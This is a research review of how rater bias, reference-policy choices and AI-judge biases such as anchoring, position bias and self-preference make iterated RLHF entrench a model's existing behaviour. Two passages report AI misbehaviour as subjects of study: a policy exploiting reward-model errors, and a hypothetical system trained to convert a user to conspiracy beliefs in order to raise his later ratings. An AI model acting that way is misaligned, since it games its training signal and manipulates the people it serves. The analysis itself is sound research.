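The width of this zone depends heavily on λ, and published estimates of λ disagree. At 1.31, the average that Walasek and colleagues found for gambles, the policy would stay at any length between about 153 and 262 words. At 0.92, the figure Zeif and Yechiam found for small stakes, there is no such zone. Raters would accept some changes in both directions, and the model's outputs could get longer one month and shorter the next. If half the raters had a λ of 2 and half a λ of 0.5, and the reward model learned their average, the zone would run from 160 to 250 words.

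Real labels are also noisy, so raters "refuse" a change only in the sense that it loses more often than it wins. For a change of a few words, the vote would be close to 50:50, and an unrelated error in the reward model could move the policy across the zone. A developer can also escape the zone with an answer that is more thorough but just as brief.

The result holds only if raters use the current version as their reference point. If they instead compare the two answers with each other, the starting point doesn't matter.

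### Familiarity with the current policy

Zhang and colleagues modelled typicality bias as a bonus for text that is likely under a fixed base model. Now suppose that the bonus depends on the current policy instead, because raters come to like what they have been reading. The reward in round t is then

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

Consider two equally good answers to the sky prompt, one with a pond and one without, which the base model π₀ gives 60% and 40% of the time. If the developer always measures the KL penalty from that base model, the exact solution for each round is

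$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_0\,\pi_t^{\,\alpha/\beta}$$

When α is positive but smaller than β, each round adds less than the one before, and the policy converges to

$$\pi_\infty \;\propto\; \pi_0^{\,1/(1-\alpha/\beta)}$$

With α/β = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the split settles at 69:31. If α is at least as large as β, the bonus matches or outweighs the penalty, and the policy collapses onto the more common answer.

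Many developers measure the penalty from the latest policy instead. In that case

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

and the effect compounds for any positive α. Fatigue, which makes α negative, flattens the split. The table gives the share of pond answers:

| Round | α/β = 0.5, fixed base model | α/β = 0.5, reference updated | α/β = −0.5, fixed base model | α/β = −0.5, reference updated |
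|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 67% | 71% | 58% | 53% |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 56% | 51% |
| 4 | 69% | 89% | 57% | 51% |
| 5 | 69% | 96% | 57% | 50% |

So the same raters can produce a mild preference or near-uniformity, depending on a training choice they never see. A bias toward the base model's text, as in Zhang and colleagues' version, builds up more slowly. It stays at 65% with a fixed reference and reaches 81% after five rounds with an updated one.

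Real answers are rarely equally good, and small differences at the start can decide which one wins. Suppose the pond answer starts at 90% but the other answer is better by half a point, with α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and the reference updated each round. Unbiased raters would cut the pond answer's share to about 6% in five rounds. Raters who favor familiar answers would raise it to 97%, because its head start is worth 0.25 × log(90/10), or 0.55 points, slightly more than the other answer's half-point lead. If the better answer led by 0.6 points instead, it would gain ground in the first round and gain faster after that.

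Nobody has measured α for familiarity with the current policy. The only related estimate is Zhang and colleagues', for the base model. If two responses are equally good but one is one standard deviation more typical, a bias of that size at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more typical one by about 33 in the first round. With a fixed reference, further rounds would raise that factor only to about 40. With an updated reference, it would reach hundreds of millions after five rounds, so the less typical response would in practice stop appearing. These figures assume that raters like the current policy's text as much as they seem to like the base model's, and that none of that liking is a reward for clear writing, so they are best used to compare the two kinds of reference.

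### What happens when real models train on their own outputs

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on language models that comes close to this comparison. They first gave a model a trait such as superstitious optimism. In each later cycle, they trained the model with direct preference optimisation, always labelling its most recent outputs as preferred over those of the initial model. No human raters were involved.

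Traits often grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and used it as the reference policy. They mostly persisted or faded when each cycle restarted from the initial model. A trait grew in only one of the restarted setups, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second cycle. These results roughly match the familiarity model's prediction that growth continues when the reference is updated and levels off when it is fixed.

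The experiment assumed a bias at its maximum and tested its effect on training. It doesn't show that raters would supply such labels. Growth also had a drawback that raters would probably notice. In one example, the model's sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle.

Roe and colleagues also trained models without preference labels, directly on documents that earlier models had written, and a trait grew in only 12 of 270 such runs. Wang (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, had found, however, that sentence completions from GPT-2, a much older model, leaned further to the political right as retraining continued. This happened even with measures that prevented a general loss of quality, so a bias can grow while a model otherwise seems to work well.

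Developers differ in which of these setups they use. Anthropic's 2022 project trained a new policy each week, so only the data carried over. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) measure the penalty against a fixed base model in their theory, but note that in practice it can be measured against the previous round's policy. They study a different feedback loop, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. This loop can occur even if raters have no attachment to earlier outputs.

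### Iterated learning

Language researchers had a theory of repeated training long before RLHF. In *iterated learning*, each person learns a language from the previous learner's sentences, then produces sentences from which the next person learns. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) shows where such a chain leads if every learner follows Bayes' rule. Each learner has a *prior*, the probability they give to each possible language before hearing anything, and updates it on what they hear. If learners then pick a language at random according to their updated probabilities, the chance that a learner speaks a given language approaches its prior probability as the chain grows, whichever language the chain started with.

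Two languages are enough to see why. Suppose people who hear language 1 end up speaking language 2 in 10% of cases, and people who hear language 2 end up speaking language 1 in 30%. Language 1's long-run share is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.1+0.3} = 75\%$$

A chain that starts with language 2 has a 30% chance of being in language 1 after one generation, 48% after two and 59% after three. The gap to 75% shrinks by 40% each generation. The smaller the two error rates, the longer the first language's influence lasts. If both are zero, the chain keeps its first language forever.

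Applied to model training, this is evidence against drift toward existing behaviour in the long run. The behaviours that survive are those the learners are disposed to learn, so an accidental habit of the first model should fade. The smooth-pull model behaves similarly, with the raters' ideal acting as the prior. But if a developer restarts every round from the same checkpoint, that checkpoint's tendencies are the prior, and the chain would return to existing behaviour even if no rater preferred it.

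Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners who always choose the most probable language. With these learners, the outcome still depends on the prior, but also on how much data each generation passes on. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this version to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They prove that after enough generations the learners put nearly all their belief in a single hypothesis, which is at least a local peak of the prior. For example, if a model starts with two good ways of answering and slightly favours one, the other can disappear.

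Ren and colleagues' proof includes a filtering step between generations, which removes hypotheses that fail at some task. Human feedback could serve as this filter. A good filter can remove a harmful tendency, but the prior still determines which of the remaining hypotheses is favoured. Ren and colleagues suspect that repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation carry a greater risk of amplifying a harmful bias. Their work supports the claim that existing tendencies grow over many rounds, but the growth comes from the model's own prior, and the proof does not include raters' exposure to earlier outputs.

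The theorems assume ideal learners with a shared prior. Language models only approximate such learners, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that ignoring the difference can cause models to gradually lose information about the true distribution of the data.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested predictions from iterated learning on two models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned the same base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation's model. They measured, among other things, how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without filtering, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the researchers started from artificially regular text instead, the score went from 0.52 to 0.54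 and then fell to 0.33. The two chains' scores started far apart and ended close together, as expected if the starting text matters less with each generation.

Keeping the 70% of passages that another model scored highest on tasks such as question answering prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% each time did not. The choice of what to keep therefore mattered, as in preference training, but this filter tested whether a passage communicated its content. A filter that favoured familiar passages might contribute to the decline instead, but Guo and colleagues didn't test one.

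### Retraining on outputs that people pick

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory in which people select the training data. A user sees several images from a model and picks one, as on the image service Midjourney, and the next model learns to imitate the picked images. The theory assumes that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, extended to more than two options, and that their preferences never change.

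Each round raises the average of e^r, where r is an image's score, by at least an amount proportional to how much e^r varies among the outputs. Eventually only top-scoring images remain. If users choose from a very large number of images, t rounds have the same effect as one round of KL-penalised training with β = 1/t, so five rounds are equivalent to one round at β = 0.2. The familiarity model behaves the same way when the reference moves with the policy, because each round's rewards add to those from earlier rounds.

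With unbiased users, this process moves a model away from its existing behaviour toward whatever they like best. But retraining can't produce a kind of image that the first model never makes, and images that tie for the top score keep their original proportions. In the pond example, the split would stay 60:40 in every round if the two answers were equally good, so the difference between that and the 96:4 in the table shows the effect of familiarity.

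That result assumes unlimited data and perfect imitation, but a bias can grow even if nobody intends it. In one of Ferbach and colleagues' experiments, the simulated users favoured images that a classifier recognised with confidence, whatever the images showed. The classifier was more confident about some of the ten categories than others, and the categories' shares grew steadily more uneven. When two-thirds of each round's training data were real images, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average confidence score still rose.

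Real data also puts a mathematical limit on how far the model can move. Suppose users choose between two images, and their picks make up a third of the training data, with real data making up the rest. The KL divergence from the first model then never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, no matter how many rounds follow. This limits good changes as well as bad ones. Developers who keep a large store of old comparisons in the mix, as Meta did for Llama 2, may get some of this stability, although comparisons are used to train a reward model, not to train the policy by imitation.

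*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a modest amount of real data failed to protect a model when some of the people choosing its outputs were trying to misdirect it. Those people's errors were all in the same direction. Raters who have read the same earlier outputs might also err in a shared direction, but presumably by much less.

### When raters' preferences change too

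*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. In each round, users pick from the model's outputs, a new model learns from the picks, and the users' preferences move a little toward the new model's average output. This is the closest published theory to the smooth-pull and familiarity models.

If training uses only the picked outputs, the model can settle into many different end states, in each of which it produces one kind of output and users have come to prefer that kind. Wei and colleagues prove that a kind of output takes over if it starts with a large enough share and users' tastes already lean far enough toward it. If developers mix in enough fixed reference data, the model reaches the same end state from any starting point. The familiarity model has the same two cases, with the fixed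 base model in place of the reference data.

The proof requires reference data to make up more than five-sixths of the training set even when users choose almost at random, and the required share rises as they become more decisive. At the decisiveness used in the experiments, the formula would allow only about one training sample in ten billion to be one that users picked. The researchers say their bounds cover the worst case, and their experiments support this. An image model trained on 90% real data kept producing its ten categories in nearly equal proportions for all 20 rounds, whether the simulated users began with a preference for aeroplanes or for cats.

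Without real data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the model's output to over 95% when users started out preferring them, and the output moved toward cats when users started out preferring cats. Each category began with about the same share, so this shows lock-in to the users' initial taste rather than to the model's existing behaviour. Users' preferences moved only 1% of the remaining distance toward the model each round, so over 80% of their original taste remained after 20 rounds. Fixed preferences would have given much the same result. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether exposure itself matters, and the rule that users' tastes move toward the model is an assumption.

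*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how beliefs change when many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Users make their own noisy measurements, tell the AI what they believe, and receive a combination of everyone's beliefs in reply. They treat this reply as independent evidence even though it includes their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The AI then learns from their new beliefs, and the error repeats.

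The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by two levels of trust, the AI's in each user and each user's in the AI. If the product is 1 or less, everybody's beliefs converge to the truth. If it is above 1, they converge to something false and grow ever more confident in it. A trust level of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough for beliefs to converge to something false. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a large user base doesn't make lock-in to a false belief certain.

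A developer could make a similar mistake with preference labels. If raters learned from the model that good explanations mention ponds, their votes for ponds would look like independent support for what the model already does. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, though, the group can lock in whatever view its early measurements happened to support, which need not be the first model's view. The theory also requires a question with a true answer, and there may not be one for how long an explanation should be.

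The same paper found that in a public collection of users' conversations with GPT models, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell abruptly after some new versions came out, and stayed lower. In other cases it increased. New versions also attract different users and tasks, so this is weak evidence of a feedback loop, and the messages weren't preference labels.

A model might also change people's preferences because training rewards it for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some, he rates that step at −100 but becomes a believer, and rates each later step at +100. The total over three steps is positive, so training a system to maximise Bob's ratings as he gives them should lead it to convert him. Retraining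 the reward model afterwards may not help, because Bob now sincerely asks for more conspiracy theories.

That example depends on a system that plans over several steps. A policy trained on single responses isn't rewarded for making raters easier to please later, so the example gives no reason to expect drift in ordinary preference collection. Seeing earlier outputs could still change raters as a side effect, and retraining on their new labels wouldn't fix that, just as it doesn't for Bob.

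Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the AI system and how they would have developed without it. The measure of drift used here similarly compares raters who have read earlier outputs with raters who haven't. This comparison can't determine which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for that, including going by the person's original, current or final preferences. Every rule either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system may do nothing. If raters who have read a thousand long answers sincerely prefer them, comparing these raters with an unexposed group can show that exposure caused the preference, but not which group's preferences the developer should train on.

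## AI judges that see earlier outputs or scores

An AI judge starts every call with no memory of earlier ones, so it sees an earlier output or score only if a developer puts one in the prompt, for instance by running many items through one conversation. This makes drift much easier to measure than in people, who can't choose to forget the answers they have already read. A developer can run the same judge on the same pairs with and without the earlier material and compare p₁ with p₀ directly.

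An AI judge may be an earlier version of the model it judges, share much of its training data, or be the same model, as with DeepSeek-V4 on tasks that are hard to verify. Such a judge might favour the policy's usual style even with no earlier outputs in its context. That preference wouldn't count as drift, because removing earlier outputs wouldn't change it, but it could have the same effect on training.

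### Earlier scores in the prompt

Early work on anchoring in language models copied the human experiments. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions about topics such as stock prices and the weather, with either a low or a high hint. The answers differed in the same direction as the hints in 151 of 162 comparisons. These models are long out of date, and many of the hints were useful information, such as last week's highest share price.

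In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested judges that see an earlier score for the text they are scoring. They used 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the text was also labelled a revision, with an attempt number and a "prior score". That score was a random number below 3.99, unrelated to the text, but the judges weren't told this.

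| Judge | Average change in score | Cohen's *d* | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
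| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment made 192,000 calls but used only 20 texts, and repeated calls on the same texts provide little evidence about how judges would score others. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

It isn't clear that the earlier score caused the drop, since the prompt also added an attempt number. A third condition, which only called the text a revision, usually lowered scores by less. In one creative-writing example, GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 without any of this information, 4.80 when told the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an attempt number and a score. The result was almost the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have been reacting to the news that the text had failed before, more than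 anchoring on the score. In a summarisation example, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27, which is much closer to anchoring in people.

Earlier labels had a similar effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 messages that a smaller model had checked for compliance with messaging rules, and had GPT-4.1 check them again. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the smaller model's mistakes when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The researchers also attached wrong labels to messages that the smaller model had got right. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these correctly without a label, but switched to the wrong answer on 17 of them when it saw the wrong label.

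Telling the judge to disregard the earlier material removed the average loss of accuracy in the compliance task. But it didn't help in the summarisation example, where the drop was 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points. Developers therefore can't rely on a warning without testing it on their own task.

### What this means for refinement loops

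In a refinement loop, a model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the model revises the draft until it passes. If the prompt for each new judgment includes the last score, the judge sees a failing score with every revision. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a single rescoring of unchanged texts, so any conclusion about a whole loop is extrapolated from that test.

Suppose the creative-writing pattern holds and any failing score lowers the next draft's score by 0.64 points. A revision that would get 4.4 in a fresh call then gets about 3.8 and goes back again. The penalty stays the same each round, so no revision passes until it would get more than 4.64 in a fresh call.

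A bad first score does less lasting harm in the summarisation pattern. That text got 4.25 on average without an earlier score. If we draw a straight line through the scores it got with one, an earlier score of 1 would lead to a new score of about 3.4. Feeding 3.4 back would lead to about 4.1, which passes even though the text hasn't changed. The bad first score wastes a round and then its effect mostly fades, much as the effect of a smooth pull toward the current version does over rounds of training.

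If a developer trained on these scores, revised answers would score lower than first drafts of equal quality, so training would favour whatever the model writes first. That would resemble drift toward existing behaviour. However, no judge in the experiment saw a passing earlier score, so we don't know whether a high one would raise the score of a mediocre revision.

None of this is evidence of loss aversion. An AI judge that marks a revision down after seeing a low earlier score isn't weighing a possible loss, and its behaviour wouldn't be evidence of how people weigh losses even if it were.

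### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Developers sometimes save money by having a judge rate many items in one conversation, where it can see its earlier verdicts. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 other questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The history moved the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. In 15% of cases, the most common answer over ten runs differed from the one without history.

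The shift was about twice as large on items where the model's answers already varied without a history. This fits what is expected in people, where a small bias matters most when the choice is close. The overall effect was about as large after five earlier items as after fifty. A result for language models gives no reason to think people behave the same way, but if they did, a rater's first few minutes with a model would matter as much as the following hour.

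*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the score attached to a reference answer as one part of a prompt that can bias an AI judge. A reference answer with a score is similar to the standard reply worth 100 points that human raters saw.

### Which response comes first

AI judges can be very sensitive to the order of the outputs they compare. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries changed which one won in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent of four judges, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The favoured position also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and that it was the second position in 794 of them.

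Better judges tend to have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often each judge chose the first response. The rate was 0.2 percentage points away from 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points away for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell position bias from ordinary noise. A judge that is merely inconsistent reverses its choice in at most half of pairs when the two responses swap places, by the same formula as for two human raters, 2p(1−p). Gemma 2 reversed its choice in 78.8% of pairs. A judge that ignored content and picked the first response 88% of the time would produce that figure.

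The remedy for position bias is to ask the AI judge about each pair twice, once in each order, and average the verdicts. This works better than with people, who would remember their first answer. But if the verdict flips when the order is swapped, the pair becomes a tie, so averaging removes any real preference in that pair along with the position bias. As with human raters, swapping the order also doesn't remove any preference for a familiar style.

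### Whether judges favour their own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models can recognise their own summaries of news articles, and that models that do so more reliably also favour their own summaries more. Many researchers have since tried to distinguish this *self-preference* from a judge favouring its own answers because they are better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of judges' measured preference for their own answers comes from uncertainty. A judge that answers a maths problem wrongly and then prefers its answer to a correct one may be favouring its own work, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. To separate the two, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's and checked how often the judge preferred that one. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5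 72B gave its own wrong answers 54% of its vote, only 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Across the paper's reproductions of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this comparison. In the news-summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave their own inferior summaries about half of their vote, but gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, particularly in larger models.

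*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 positions (GPT-5.6 Sol).

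These results conflict less than they seem to. Ansari and colleagues show that a judge rates its own answer higher than other judges do, but not that this rating is too high. If GPT-5.6 Sol treats discussing exceptions as part of a good medical answer, it will both write such answers and rank them highly. Those rankings could even be right, and the physicians' review that might settle this is unfinished. But whether we call this bias may not matter much to a developer worried about existing behaviour, because a model that judges itself will tend to favour answers like the ones it already gives.

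In the same study, judges also ranked conversations with a simulated patient. Self-preference was 0.57 positions when the judge saw two turns and 0.61 when it saw eight, with no clear trend in between. So seeing more of its own model's earlier turns didn't noticeably strengthen a judge's preference for that model.

Labels can affect an AI judge's ratings even when there is no writing for it to recognise as its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then rate one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels, self-preference vanished once they controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Sets labelled "your own selection" in the prompt received an average rating of about 4.9, compared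 with 4.5 for those labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had made them.

The ingredients had no prose style, so this experiment can't show whether judges favour a familiar style, but it does give developers a good reason to leave authorship out of the prompt. Oddly, when Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Perhaps "your own" is a stronger cue than a model name, which the judge may not connect with itself.

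### Is predictability the cause?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that AI judges favor their own outputs because they favor predictable text. They found that judges gave predictable (low-perplexity) text higher ratings than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so the model would rate that text higher even without recognizing it as its own.

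Awuni and colleagues found support for this in four open model families. No judge evaluated its own text, but each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The judges also assigned about twice as much probability per token to their own family's text as to text from other families. Adding this probability to the statistical model reduced the same-family effect by 61%. They don't claim that it caused 61% of the effect, because text that is easy for a judge to predict may also have qualities that merit its support.

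Other results suggest that predictability isn't the whole explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own programming answers when the comparison was limited to the quarter of answers they found most predictable. On health questions, this preference almost disappeared in that quarter. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation, of about −0.3 to −0.4, between perplexity and a judge's preference when the two answers could be in different languages.

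If judges do prefer predictable text, they might have learned that preference during the same training that makes models write predictably. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with 7-billion-parameter models from two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each stage of training wrote very short stories, then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family, with each pair shown in both orders.

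Training changed the models' writing far more than their judging. Measured by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than their own base model's, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. But when the models judged which story was better, training didn't increase any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the data can't exclude an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

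This counts against the idea that assistant training gives judges a general preference for typical text, at least in small models. It doesn't test self-preference, because no judge read stories from its own model family. Each pair also came from two different stages of training, so a preference for later models' stories could have hidden a preference for predictable ones.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix that second problem by making pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, but they failed. Sampling more randomly made the stories less predictable and also made some of them incoherent. In one, a river "hasn't existed for centuries" and yet is missing from a map. When they rated the stories without knowing how each was made, the two researchers preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. Estimates of typicality bias in people face the same difficulty.

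### Remedies that are easier than with people

Starting a fresh context for each judgment completely removes earlier scores and verdicts, which a rest break can't do for a human rater. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it, as does Temkit. It costs more because the prompt has to repeat the instructions each time, and earlier turns of a conversation still have to be included when the judge needs them to understand the request.

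Neither a fresh context nor a swapped order removes self-preference. The judges in the medical study ranked unnamed answers in random order and still favoured their own. A judge from another model family addresses this more directly but introduces that family's preferences. A panel from several families reduces the influence of any one family's preferences, provided that no family supplies both many of the judges and many of the answers. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, when one judge came from the same family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

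Some preferences could persist despite all of this because model families have so much in common. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that the two families' trained models were largely similar in which stories had become more familiar through training, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80. The policy's style may therefore already be quite familiar to a judge from another company, though the results give little evidence that the judge would reward that style.

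A preference for length is the more obvious example of one that persists. In the medical study, which used judges from four model families and randomised the order, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher on average. Longer medical answers may well be more complete. But if the policy already writes long answers, replacing the judge or clearing the judge's context is unlikely to shorten them.

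## Telling rater bias from other causes, and reducing it

A model may still write long answers after several rounds of training because its raters have become attached to long answers. This can also happen when every label is unbiased, because the training method may hold the policy near its starting point or the reward model may have learned something false. Raters may also never have had a good short answer to choose, and some of them may have let an AI choose for them. These causes show up differently in the data, and most remedies address only one or two of them.

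### What training does to unbiased labels

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses KL-penalised training with a reward model that captures people's preferences perfectly. When the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 1, the trained policy's odds of giving A rather than B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds that a rater chooses A. In the paper's example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the trained policy favours apples by 90% to 10%. This happens if the reference policy already favours apples 79% of the time. If people are evenly split, the trained policy keeps the reference policy's split.

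Retraining on the same labels with a smaller β can distinguish this from rater bias, because a weaker penalty reduces the reference policy's influence but amplifies any bias in the labels. Suppose two answers are equally good and the reference policy gives the familiar one 60% of the time. With unbiased labels, the familiar answer stays at 60% whatever β is. If exposure has added 0.2 points to its score, its share rises to 65% at β = 1 and to 92% at β = 0.1.

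Training also magnifies genuine preferences. If 51% of people prefer A, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 0.04 points. Starting from an even split, training moves A's share to 60% at β = 0.1 and to 98% at β = 0.01. With no penalty, the trained model would give only A. Unlike attachment to the current model, this amplification favours whichever answer the majority prefers. If the 51% prefer the less typical answer, training moves the model away from its existing behaviour.

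Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model gives each answer as often as people would choose it. Used alone, this term made a 1.3-billion-parameter model write nonsense. Applying it only to text that was plausible under the reference policy reduced the mismatch with people's preferences by 29% to 41%. Whether a developer should want this depends on the use. If 70% of users want apples, a model that always offers apples pleases 70% of them, while one that randomly offers apples 70% of the time pleases only 58%.

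A model's habit, such as writing long answers, can also persist because the model rarely produces an alternative for raters to choose. Researchers can test this by adding short explanations from other sources. Raters attached to long answers will still reject the short ones more often than their quality warrants, but unbiased raters will not.

### Errors that build up in the reward model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training without human raters. Instead, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, then trained a policy with 410 million parameters against those smaller models. The simulated rater stayed the same throughout and had no memory of earlier rounds, so exposure to earlier outputs can't explain any change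 between rounds.

The best results came from keeping all earlier labels and restarting the policy from the same initial checkpoint each round. The learned reward then moved closer to the simulated rater's, though improvements were small after about three rounds. A developer who saw a similar slowdown with human raters might wrongly conclude that the raters no longer wanted change.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse. The policy exploited reward-model errors in the second round and did not recover. Its average score from the simulated rater never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs. So a policy can get stuck in its existing behaviour even if the rater has no attachment to that behaviour.

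Reward-model error and exposure bias produce different patterns of disagreement. If the reward model is wrong, it will give high scores to outputs that raters dislike, however many of the model's earlier outputs they have read. If exposure has biased the labels, experienced raters will tend to agree with the reward model, and newcomers won't. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the usual check, testing a reward model on held-out labels from the same raters, can't reveal a bias that affects both sets of labels.

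### Raters who use AI or stop trying

In September 2026 Cox reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. One contractor said people were let go for this "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it bans language models and removes anyone it catches using one. These accounts are reason to take the practice seriously, but they don't show how many labels it affects.

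A rater who pastes both responses into a chatbot passes on the chatbot's preferences. If the chatbot belongs to the same family as the policy, the labels may favour the policy's usual style, as they might if the rater had grown used to it. But the chatbot's preference would be as strong on the rater's first day as later, and wouldn't depend on what the rater had read. A developer could run the likely chatbots on the same pairs and look for raters whose choices match one of them unusually well.

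Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst output on purpose. If a tenth of labels are random, the reward model scores a one-point lead in quality as 0.89 points, or as 0.78 if a tenth are deliberately wrong. Weaker preferences leave the policy closer to the reference model, so careless or hostile rating can also slow change. However, such rating weakens preferences for familiar and unfamiliar answers alike, while attachment to the current model weakens only preferences for unfamiliar ones.

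Fatigue can also make honest raters less accurate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) found 18 people classifying small images whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They were less than 1% of the dataset's more than 2,500 annotators, and choosing between long texts may be more tiring or less. Still, raters who have read many earlier outputs have also worked longer, so a fair comparison group needs to have done a similar amount of work.

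### An experiment that would measure drift

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned preference raters to see or not see a model's earlier outputs before judging new ones. The closest studies are of chatbot users, and their results are mixed.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed 1,996 people for a month. On average, people found AI that sought a relationship with them more engaging and likeable than AI that avoided one, but the appeal faded with exposure, while ratings of helpfulness stayed stable. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. Both results can be right, because people may get used to turning to an AI while tiring of a particular manner. Neither study had people choose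 between two responses to the same prompt.

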